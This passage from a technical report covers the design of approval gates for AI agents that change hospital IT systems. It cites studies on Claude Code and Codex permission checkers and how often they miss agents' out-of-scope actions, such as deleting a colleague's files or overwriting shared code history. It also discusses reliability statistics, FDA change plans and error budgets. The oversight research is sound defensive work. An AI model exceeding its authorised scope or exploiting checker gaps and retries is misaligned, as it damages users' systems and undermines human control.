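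There were only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. Bad changes are much rarer at the hospital, so its reviewers' job is more like that of Anthropic's testers.

Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions referred to them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. It isn't clear why they were more lenient, but an "ask" rule leaves each decision until the action comes up. The hospital should use such a rule only where a reviewer will have time to decide.

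The design of an approval request can make review easier. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting people reject either a single action or the agent's whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

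An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate instead of using one measured elsewhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank's agent should count as supervised only if the logs show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes refuse them. It also suggests occasionally planting a proposal that is wrong but harmless. If the hospital planted 40 faulty firewall requests over a year and its reviewers stopped 20, the catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%. The gate would have to discard any planted request that a reviewer approved.

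### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts Claude Code's actions into three tiers, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained in March 2026:

1. Actions that cannot alter anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because version control lets people inspect and reverse them.
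3. Everything else goes to the model checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checker works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again in the second stage and reasons before it decides. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action.

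Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 of its employees' ordinary actions and on 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted.

| | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An action can run if either stage clears it, so the second stage reduces false blocks but adds misses. It prevents about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 acceptable actions and adds about ten misses in every 100 bad ones. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

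Anthropic could instead have had a person review everything the first stage flagged. To match the second stage, that person would have to stop 89% of the bad actions among those flagged (83% divided by 93.4%). Few people could keep that up all day when most of the flagged actions were false alarms.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history.

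After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to answer the prompts. The limit matters because every retry gives a bad action another chance to get through. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass is 43%. The real figure is probably lower, since a checker that blocks an action once will tend to block similar ones. If no person is available when the limit is reached, the action does not run, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

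OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar checker. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The checker reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask a person three times. A person is much more likely to read three requests than 720. In a separate test, the checker caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour.

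Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health records, start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. This advice supports keeping a person in charge of tiers C and D at the hospital.

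### Limits that nobody had stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reported much worse results for the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The study used 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key that determined which objects the agent was allowed to change. The agents proposed 143 actions outside those limits, and the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of them, depending on the product.

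In one task, a user asked an agent to delete stale experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

This was typical, as 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A more capable model cannot apply a rule it has not been given, and stronger models did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give second-stage verdicts, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

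The researchers then gave the recorded actions to the same checkers again, first with the original request and then with a short statement of the authorised scope added.

| Product | Misses in the original run | Misses when rechecked | Misses with the scope stated | False blocks when rechecked | False blocks with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
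| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first two columns differ because the checkers were inconsistent. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. Stating the scope had a far larger effect than this variation. It reduced both misses and false blocks, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks.

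The agents also behaved better when they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated. They proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the scopes from the answer key. A busy hospital engineer's scope will leave things out, and nobody tested incomplete or mistaken scopes.

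A complete scope also helps little if the checker cannot tell which object a command affects. For example, it cannot tell who owns job 4127 from a command to cancel it. In a common test across nine models, checkers that had the scope but not the earlier tool outputs missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they had the outputs. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool outputs from its checker because they may contain text that manipulates it. The hospital's gate could avoid this problem by looking up the owner in its own inventory and giving the checker only that fact.

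Sometimes the only way to learn what a command does is to run it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the checker a short report of the effects. On tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, harm fell from 17.6% of tasks to 7.8%. False blocks on harmless versions of the same tasks fell from 61.8% to 1.0%. The hospital could similarly load a proposed firewall rule into a copy of the firewall and list the connections the rule would newly allow.

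Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately, and it sometimes approved out-of-scope actions despite giving them low authorisation ratings. In one run with the scope stated, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The hospital's gate avoids this because a change must pass its scope and risk checks separately.

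### Why the two sets of results differ

Claude Code's checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' original run. The rates differ mainly because Anthropic tested whether the checker could recognise danger, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it could recognise a lack of permission. A command that wipes a live database looks dangerous whoever requests it. But deleting one employee's old files looks much like deleting another's, so the checker can only tell them apart with a rule about ownership.

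The choice of cases widened the gap. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that leaves the scope ambiguous on purpose. Their Claude Code figure also comes from only 24 actions. The 17% miss rate from March, which lies between the two results, comes from real cases in which the agent did something dangerous, but the checker often had to work out what the user had agreed to.

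Neither group compared the checker with an engineer who knows the system well. Yang and colleagues had no human reviewers, and Anthropic's testers were working on an unfamiliar system. An engineer who has spent years at the hospital knows that another team owns the pharmacy's servers, even if the ticket does not mention it. That engineer may well be better than a checker at catching changes that break unwritten rules, if they are still reading the requests. Writing the rules down gives the checker much of the same knowledge and also helps whoever replaces the engineer.

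### Writing an authorised scope

The exact target is the most important thing to state in a request. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations task, with requests that varied in how precisely they specified the action and its target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the request named one exact target, compared with 8.6% when the description could fit several targets. Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

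The agents acted almost as often on a shared live system as on a contained one (64.0% of runs against 65.5%), so the approval rules have to take a change's scope into account. Agents also went too far most often when changing shared systems such as traffic routing, in 60% to 77% of runs, compared with 38% or less for other kinds of task. The tests included some small models, and newer ones may guess less often, but a firewall is also a shared system, so the effects of a wrong guess can spread.

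Suppose a clinic manager sends the hospital's agent this request: "Let the new appointment-reminder company connect to the booking system." The agent could satisfy it by opening the booking server to the whole internet. Before the agent starts, the team that owns the firewall should turn the request into a scope such as this:

> For ticket 4127, the agent may propose one new rule on the outpatient firewall. The rule may admit encrypted web traffic (TCP port 443) from 203.0.113.10 and 203.0.113.11 to the live booking server. It must expire on 31 March. The agent may not edit or delete existing rules or address groups, or affect the pump network. It also may not use "any" as a source, destination or port. If the connection needs anything else, the agent must stop and ask the firewall team.

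The scope states the action (propose one rule), the exact objects (two outside addresses and one server) and the environment (the live outpatient network). It also lists who can answer questions, and its last sentence covers anything the author forgot to specify. The scope expires on a fixed date, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

A good way to test a scope is to try it on changes that nearly fit.

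| Proposed change | In scope? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Admit port 443 from 203.0.113.10 to the booking server until 31 March | Yes | It matches every condition |
| Admit port 443 from any address to the booking server | No | The source is too broad |
| Admit all ports from 203.0.113.10 to the booking server | No | The ticket needs only one port |
| Add 203.0.113.10 to the existing "trusted partners" group | No | Other rules use the group, so the company could reach other servers |
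| Delete an old rule that blocks the connection | No | The old rule may also protect something else |

The fourth change is the easiest to overlook, because it mentions only the right company and address. Spelling out exclusions seems to help checkers with such cases. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on invented coding-agent actions. With a one-sentence definition of each forbidden kind of action, one model detected 89.3% of the hazards but interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. With examples of what each rule did and did not cover, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. Beno works for a company that makes such a gate, but Yang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. For three strong models, ordinary paragraphs worked about as well as lists of examples.

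An ordinary program can check the addresses, port and expiry date exactly, so the hospital should not leave those to a model's judgement. A model checker is more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the proposed rule serves the ticket's purpose.

The scope must also be stored where the agent can't lose or edit it. Claude Code's checker applies limits that a user states in conversation, but Anthropic warns that these limits can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks the action before it reaches the checker. The hospital can store each scope in the gate and let only the firewall team change it.

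Permission for exceptions should be just as specific. Anthropic's checker does not treat a general request as consent to a particular destructive act. A firewall team that wants the agent to delete an old rule should name the rule and approve only that deletion, because "you can delete rules" would authorise far more than the ticket requires.

A firewall rule can be in scope and still be unsafe. The reminder company's computers might be compromised, or the booking server might have a flaw that the new connection exposes. So the rule still goes to a person, who can focus on those dangers because the gate has already checked the addresses.

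### Dividing the hospital's reviews

Wu and colleagues' checker cost about two cents per task. At that price, a model check is worth running on nearly every change under the formula that compares review cost with prevented losses. The hospital can use a checker in all four tiers but give it less authority as the possible harm rises.

| Tier | Model checker | Person |
|---|---|---|
| A (test-server restarts) | Blocks restarts that are out of scope | Sees repeated blocks and restarts over either risk limit or the budget |
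| B (laptop patches) | Blocks patches that are out of scope or plainly dangerous | Reviews patches over either risk limit or the budget |
| C (firewall changes) | Can block a rule but not approve it | Approves every rule, with a list of the connections it would newly allow |
| D (pump-server patches) | Can block a patch but not approve it | Approves every patch, with time set aside |

A model checker should not yet replace the person in tier B. The experiments measured whether checkers could recognise dangerous or unauthorised commands, which is a different skill from predicting whether an authorised patch will crash a laptop. The hospital could have a checker assess the held patches for some months and compare its catch rate with the reviewers' before relying on it.

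Tiers C and D need 100 reviews a month, or about five each working day, which leaves time to read every request properly. Tier B could add several hundred more. The hospital should assign Tier B reviews to different people, so that the engineer who approves a pump patch has not just clicked through fifty laptop patches.

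## Showing that a class of changes can run unattended

An organisation can start by having a person approve every change in a class, but it then has to decide what evidence would justify ending that requirement. Organisations usually give an agent more freedom in stages. The agent first recommends changes for people to make, then makes them itself with prior approval, then with review afterwards, and finally alone.

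### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends while people act | How often the agent's choice differs from an engineer's | Whether the agent's version would have worked, or whether the agent can carry it out |
| Acts with approval | Faults in carrying out approved changes; how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal | How the agent would do without the reviewer |
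| Acts with later review | The failure rate without prior approval; how fast staff notice and reverse a failure | Very rare failures, and harm that nobody looks for |
| Acts alone | The failure rate over years | Silent failures, unless people still inspect a random sample |

In the first stage, engineers should make their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Otherwise they may follow it, and the rate of agreement will be too high. If the agent and the engineers differ on 40 laptop patches out of 1,000, somebody who doesn't know which decisions were the agent's should review both decisions for each of the 40 patches to judge who was wrong.

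The record from the second stage is easy to misread because it reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 1,000 patches, reviewers stop three bad ones, and the other 997 install without trouble. Without the reviewers, at least three patches would have failed, and that rate of at least 0.3% is above tier B's threshold of 0.2%. The hospital should therefore judge each patch as the agent first proposed it, and count a rejected one as a failure unless a test shows that it was harmless.

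Hsu and colleagues would not count an agent as supervised if its reviewers approve changes without reading them. Such approval makes the record a better guide to how the agent would perform alone, but it also means the hospital has been running the risk of unattended changes without having decided to.

Reviewing changes after they are made lets some real failures through, so it should begin with changes whose failures do little harm. Engineers should inspect a random sample of changes while they can still reverse them. Before the agent acts alone, the hospital also needs to test what happens when something goes wrong. For agents that act without prior approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the system can halt a dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve important data and recover. They argue that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be less dangerous than one that depends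 on an inattentive person.

The length of each stage should depend on the number of changes. The 60-day record that Meta's RADAR requires would cover about 2,000 of the hospital's laptop patches but only 180 of its firewall changes.

### The rule of three

Suppose the changes in a class fail independently, each with probability p. The chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

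(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate after 1,500 changes with no failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,500 changes are too few to establish that.

| Tier and failure rate to rule out | Clean changes needed | Time at the hospital's present volume |
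|---|---|---|
| A, threshold of 8% | About 38 | Under two days |
| A, budget rate of 0.44% | About 680 | About three weeks |
| B, threshold of 0.2% | 1,500 | Six weeks |
| B, budget rate of 0.04% | 7,500 | Seven and a half months |
| C, threshold of 0.004% | 75,000 | About 69 years |
| C, if staging and rollback cut the loss to $20,000 (0.2%) | 1,500 | About 17 months |

These figures use a one-sided bound. The intervals in the gate's earlier test leave 2.5% at each end, which raises the 3 to about 3.7. A gate that keeps those intervals therefore needs about 1,850 clean patches for tier B instead of 1,500.

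The hospital can start running some tier B patches unattended before seven and a half months have passed. After 1,500 clean patches, counting one imaginary failure gives a cautious estimate of 1 failure in 1,500 patches, or about $13 of expected loss per patch. At that rate, about 600 patches a month could run unattended within the $8,000 budget. After 2,500 clean patches, all 1,000 could. The full seven and a half months are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the tier's true average loss is within the budget.

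A good agent can also fail the test through bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, four times better than tier B's budget requires, the chance of 7,500 clean patches in a row is only 47%. The trial can continue after a failure, but it will need more patches. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3, so tier B's 0.2% would need about 2,400 patches with one failure or 3,150 with two. The hospital should decide before the trial how many failures it will allow.

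Engineers must not restart the count after each failure and keep going until they get a run with no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing the 1,500-patch test on one attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14. But if engineers find and fix the cause of a failure, they can start again, as long as they discard the earlier successes along with the failure.

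### Reducing the harm instead of waiting

A 69-year trial of firewall changes is impractical, so reducing the loss from each failure is more promising. If a failure costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 0.2%, the same as tier B's, and 1,500 changes without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below it.

The lower loss needs evidence too. Suppose a fault costs $10,000 if the rollback works and $1,000,000 if it doesn't. The average loss per fault stays within $20,000 only if the rollback fails for no more than about 1% of faults. By the rule of three, about 300 rehearsals without a failure would show this. Engineers could finish the rehearsals in days by loading deliberately faulty rules into a copy of the firewall, but the planted faults would need to resemble real ones.

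This may work for rules whose faults show up within minutes, but not for a rule that exposes patients' records. If only half of the 90 monthly changes qualify, the trial takes nearly three years. The board would also have to raise tier C's budget from zero. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the expected loss from a month's 90 changes would be $3,600.

### When a clean record proves less than it seems

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, but automated changes often fail together. Suppose the 1,500 laptop installations consist of 30 different patches, each installed on 50 machines. If a faulty patch fails on every machine, the hospital has run only 30 independent trials, and the bound on the chance that the next patch is faulty is about 10%.

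With most faults, the outcomes on different machines are partly correlated. A rough correction from survey statistics divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of machines per patch and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,500 installations count as about 254 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. The hospital can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so it has to assume a value based on its experience of other faults.

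Several agents can also share a fault. Hsu and colleagues point out that on a platform where staff build many agents, one compromised tool or an overly broad template for access rights would affect all of them, even though the assessment of each agent might look fine. Combining the agents' clean records would not reveal such a fault. Hsu and colleagues propose making a separate claim about the platform, for example that no agent on it can reach data outside its authorised context. One counterexample disproves such a claim, so deliberately searching for one provides better evidence than counting successes.

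Unnoticed failures also weaken the record. If staff notice only a share s of failures, a record of n changes with no known failures gives an upper bound of 3/(sn) on the failure rate. For laptop crashes, s is close to 1 because users complain. For firewall rules that admit too much traffic, s might be 10%, and the hospital would then need 15,000 clean changes instead of 1,500, which would take almost 14 years instead of 17 months. The hospital can raise s by scanning the network for newly opened connections after each change. It can measure s by planting faults in a test network and counting how many its monitoring finds.

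Replacing the agent's model casts doubt on its whole record. Hsu and colleagues treat an agent's assessment as ordinarily void after a model change that can alter tested behaviour, or after an addition such as a more consequential type of action. They also mention making approval lapse after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it. If the hospital's supplier replaced the model every three months, each version would install only about 3,000 laptop patches, and none would reach the 7,500 that tier B's budget rate requires.

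When a new model replaces an old one, replaying old requests can preserve some of the evidence. Suppose the new model, given 3,000 recorded requests, proposes the same patch, settings and machines in 2,910 of them. The old outcomes still apply to those, because the gate would have carried out the same commands. Engineers can concentrate on the 90 that differ. Replay provides little evidence about new kinds of request, so the new model should still require approval for those at first.

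### Littlewood and Strigini on very high reliability

The 69-year figure is a mild example of a general problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A limit that strict can make sense, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and they argued that no feasible test could show that complex software meets the requirement.

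Their central calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful belief and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is 50%. However long a system has run without failure, this observer can give it only even odds of running that long again without one. Roughly the same holds if we count changes instead of hours, so after 1,500 clean laptop patches, the observer would see about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 1,500.

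Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the testing time almost twelvefold raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in some large systems repairs eventually became as likely to make the system worse as better.

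They argued that nobody can know a software system is very reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, though they did not deny that such software exists.

### What prior evidence and proof can add

A strong prior belief can shorten a trial. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as b earlier clean changes, so the 95% upper bound after n clean changes in the trial is 3/(b + n). If 49 other hospitals had each made 1,500 clean firewall changes with the same agent, b would be 73,500. The hospital's own 1,500 would bring the total to the 75,000 that tier C needs.

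But the prior evidence would then make up 98% of the total, and it counts in full only if the other hospitals' networks, rules and monitoring are similar. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that no good measure of similarity exists. Confidence in the supplier helps even less. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%, far below the reliability a firewall requires.

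Formal proof can rule out some failures without a trial. For example, a program can analyse a complete set of firewall rules and prove that none of them lets traffic from the internet reach the pump network. Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about how much software proofs could cover, which looks dated now that engineers have proved important properties of whole compilers and operating-system kernels. They also saw two weaknesses in proofs. A proof may contain an error, a risk they expected better techniques to reduce. It also applies to a formal description that may not match the real system, which is still a problem.

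For the firewall, the mismatch would probably be in the inventory. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative calculation that assumes the system fails whenever an assumption behind its design is false. By that calculation, a perfect proof would meet tier C's 0.004% threshold only if the inventory were wrong for no more than 1 rule in 25,000. A proof is still useful because checking an inventory is easier than waiting 69 years, but evidence is needed even with a proof.

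They also recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software. Under draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other protections had to provide any further reduction in risk. This approach suits the hospital's pump server, because showing by trial that a patch has no more than a 1-in-1.2-million chance of killing someone would take 3.6 million clean patches, or 30,000 years. A separate dose limit inside each pump would protect patients whether or not anyone could prove the patch safe, and a person would still approve each patch.

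### Approving planned changes to medical devices

Even when a class of changes has a good trial record, somebody still has to approve it and write down its limits. ITIL's standard changes are a simple form of advance approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a much more detailed form.

A manufacturer must normally get the FDA's authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The current guidance for devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 version explains in detail:

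1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. It also says whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

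The FDA advises manufacturers to include in a change plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. It will consider plans that let the software update itself, and suggests setting boundaries on those updates. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and a change to the plan itself will generally need a new submission.

The agency's hypothetical examples show how narrowly a plan can limit changes. In one, software warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real cases. The manufacturer can release a retrained model that meets these conditions. If the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan has no test for it.

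In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the change, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. Like the nuclear rule on methods of evaluation, this requirement prevents a manufacturer from substituting an easier test.

### A real update under a plan

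Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

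The test ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan's protocol required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

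Version 2 passed, since both intervals lie well above −10. The results don't show that it is better, because the first row reflects a difference of three patients. The software sensibly falls back to version 1 whenever a patient's lung capacity is missing.

The margin looks generous, since a drop of 10 points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 found. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version, as IMVARIA did here, at least prevents small losses from accumulating over a series of updates. The hospital should do the same when it replaces its agent's model. It should also refresh the test cases occasionally, because the results would gradually become too favourable if it used the same cases to choose every new version.

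### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 72% of the plans had public documents covering all four elements the study looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

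Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and Innolitics, a consultancy, found 30 among 295 from 2025. Those two counts total more than 43, so the studies must have counted differently. The newest figure, from Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), is 12 of 86 devices authorised between April and June 2026 (14%).

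Uptake may be low partly because the alternative is often quick. In the same quarter, the median review took 170.5 days by the traditional route but 29 days by a shorter route for certain changes to a manufacturer's own device. A plan that takes months to prepare is worthwhile mainly for a manufacturer that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly. Advance approval makes much more sense for the hospital's agent, with its 1,000 laptop patches a month, than for most medical devices.

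### The European rule

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider specifies in advance. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

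The FDA's plans also cover updates that engineers make by hand. The Act's exemption for learning systems doesn't mention these, but the Act counts a change as a substantial modification only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it. A bigger difference is that for many high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, the Act lets providers do the assessment themselves, so the planned changes may get no outside approval. Medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law also get one under the Act.

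The 2024 text of the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the consolidated text before relying on these dates.

### A plan for some of the hospital's firewall rules

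The hospital could apply the FDA's three parts to a narrow class of firewall changes, such as temporary rules that block one outside address from reaching the office network. The description would limit each rule to a single address and 24 hours, and exclude addresses that clinical systems use. The protocol would require a trial on a copy of the firewall, automatic rollback, and a record of 1,500 clean changes before the agent could act without approval. The impact assessment would cover what happens if the inventory is wrong and the blocked address belongs to a company that pharmacists depend on. The people responsible for tier C would approve the plan, and only they could change it.

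## Revising thresholds after experience and incidents

A threshold depends on how much damage a failure does, how much effort a review takes and how many bad changes a reviewer catches. When one of these factors shifts, revising the threshold only requires recalculating it. Revising it in response to results is harder, because a good month or a bad week may be due to chance.

### Error budgets

In site reliability engineering, an approach to running large online services that began at Google, teams typically use an error budget to decide when to take fewer risks. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. A service that handles 10 million requests in that period may fail 10,000 of them, so a bad release that causes 6,000 failures uses 60% of the budget. Measured in time, the budget is about 43 minutes of complete outage.

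The team also watches how fast it is using the budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed one. If 1% of requests are failing and the allowed rate is 0.1%, the burn rate is 10, and a 30-day budget will last three days.

Once the budget runs out, a typical policy stops all new releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. Developers and operators agree to this in advance so they don't have to argue about it during an outage. Developers may keep releasing while some budget remains. A team that never uses its budget may be too cautious.

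The hospital's tier B already has a budget of $96,000 a year. The gate's running total counts each patch's *estimated* loss against that budget, whereas an error budget counts *actual* losses. The hospital needs both, because the running total would stay within its limit even if every estimate were ten times too low.

Each laptop failure costs $20,000, so a fifth failure within 12 months would exhaust the budget. If the true failure rate is the 0.04% that the budget allows, there is about a 52% chance of five or more failures in a year. At half that rate, the chance is about 10%. The hospital could add an alarm for four failures in three months, which would catch a sudden deterioration sooner. The chance of triggering it is 3% at the budgeted rate and 85% at five times that rate.

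When the budget runs out, the hospital should stop unattended patching but keep patching, since unpatched laptops are exposed to attack. Reviewing all 1,000 patches would cost $40,000 a month. A cheaper response is to halve the threshold from 0.126% to 0.063%. If the patches' risks are spread evenly up to 0.2%, this sends another 315 patches a month to reviewers, costs $12,600, and prevents about $6,000 of expected losses if the reviewers make no mistakes. On cost alone, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the true risks are more than about twice the estimates, so the hospital should check the estimates first after overspending.

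Error budgets are little use for tiers C and D, whose budgets for unattended failures are zero. A year without a firewall failure does not make a later one acceptable, and no budget should allow for injuries from pump server failures.

### Meta's looser limit

Meta loosened RADAR's risk-score limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues report that engineers later reversed the changes RADAR reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and that the rate of serious incidents was a fiftieth of that for other changes. They conclude that the looser limit let more changes through without making releases less safe.

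This is weak evidence for the move. RADAR approves only changes that its risk model, model checker and fixed rules all accept, and such changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. This selection effect can be large. In Abreu and colleagues' comparison of Meta's risk models, the half of changes that the language model ranked safest had about an eighth of the incident rate of the other half.

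The figures also combine all 535,290 changes that RADAR has reviewed, with no separate result for those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. This could hide a higher incident rate in that new band. As an invented example, suppose RADAR has reviewed 500,000 changes with 50 incidents, a rate of 0.01%, while other changes cause incidents 0.5% of the time. If 400,000 changes from the old band caused 10 of the incidents and 100,000 from the new band caused 40, the new band would be 16 times as risky as the old one, but RADAR's overall rate would still be one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

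The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR released only 331,720 of the changes it reviewed. If the other 38% never went live, they could not have caused an incident, and the rate per released change would be about 1.6 times as high. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They also give no approval rate from before the move, so the gain in approvals is unknown.

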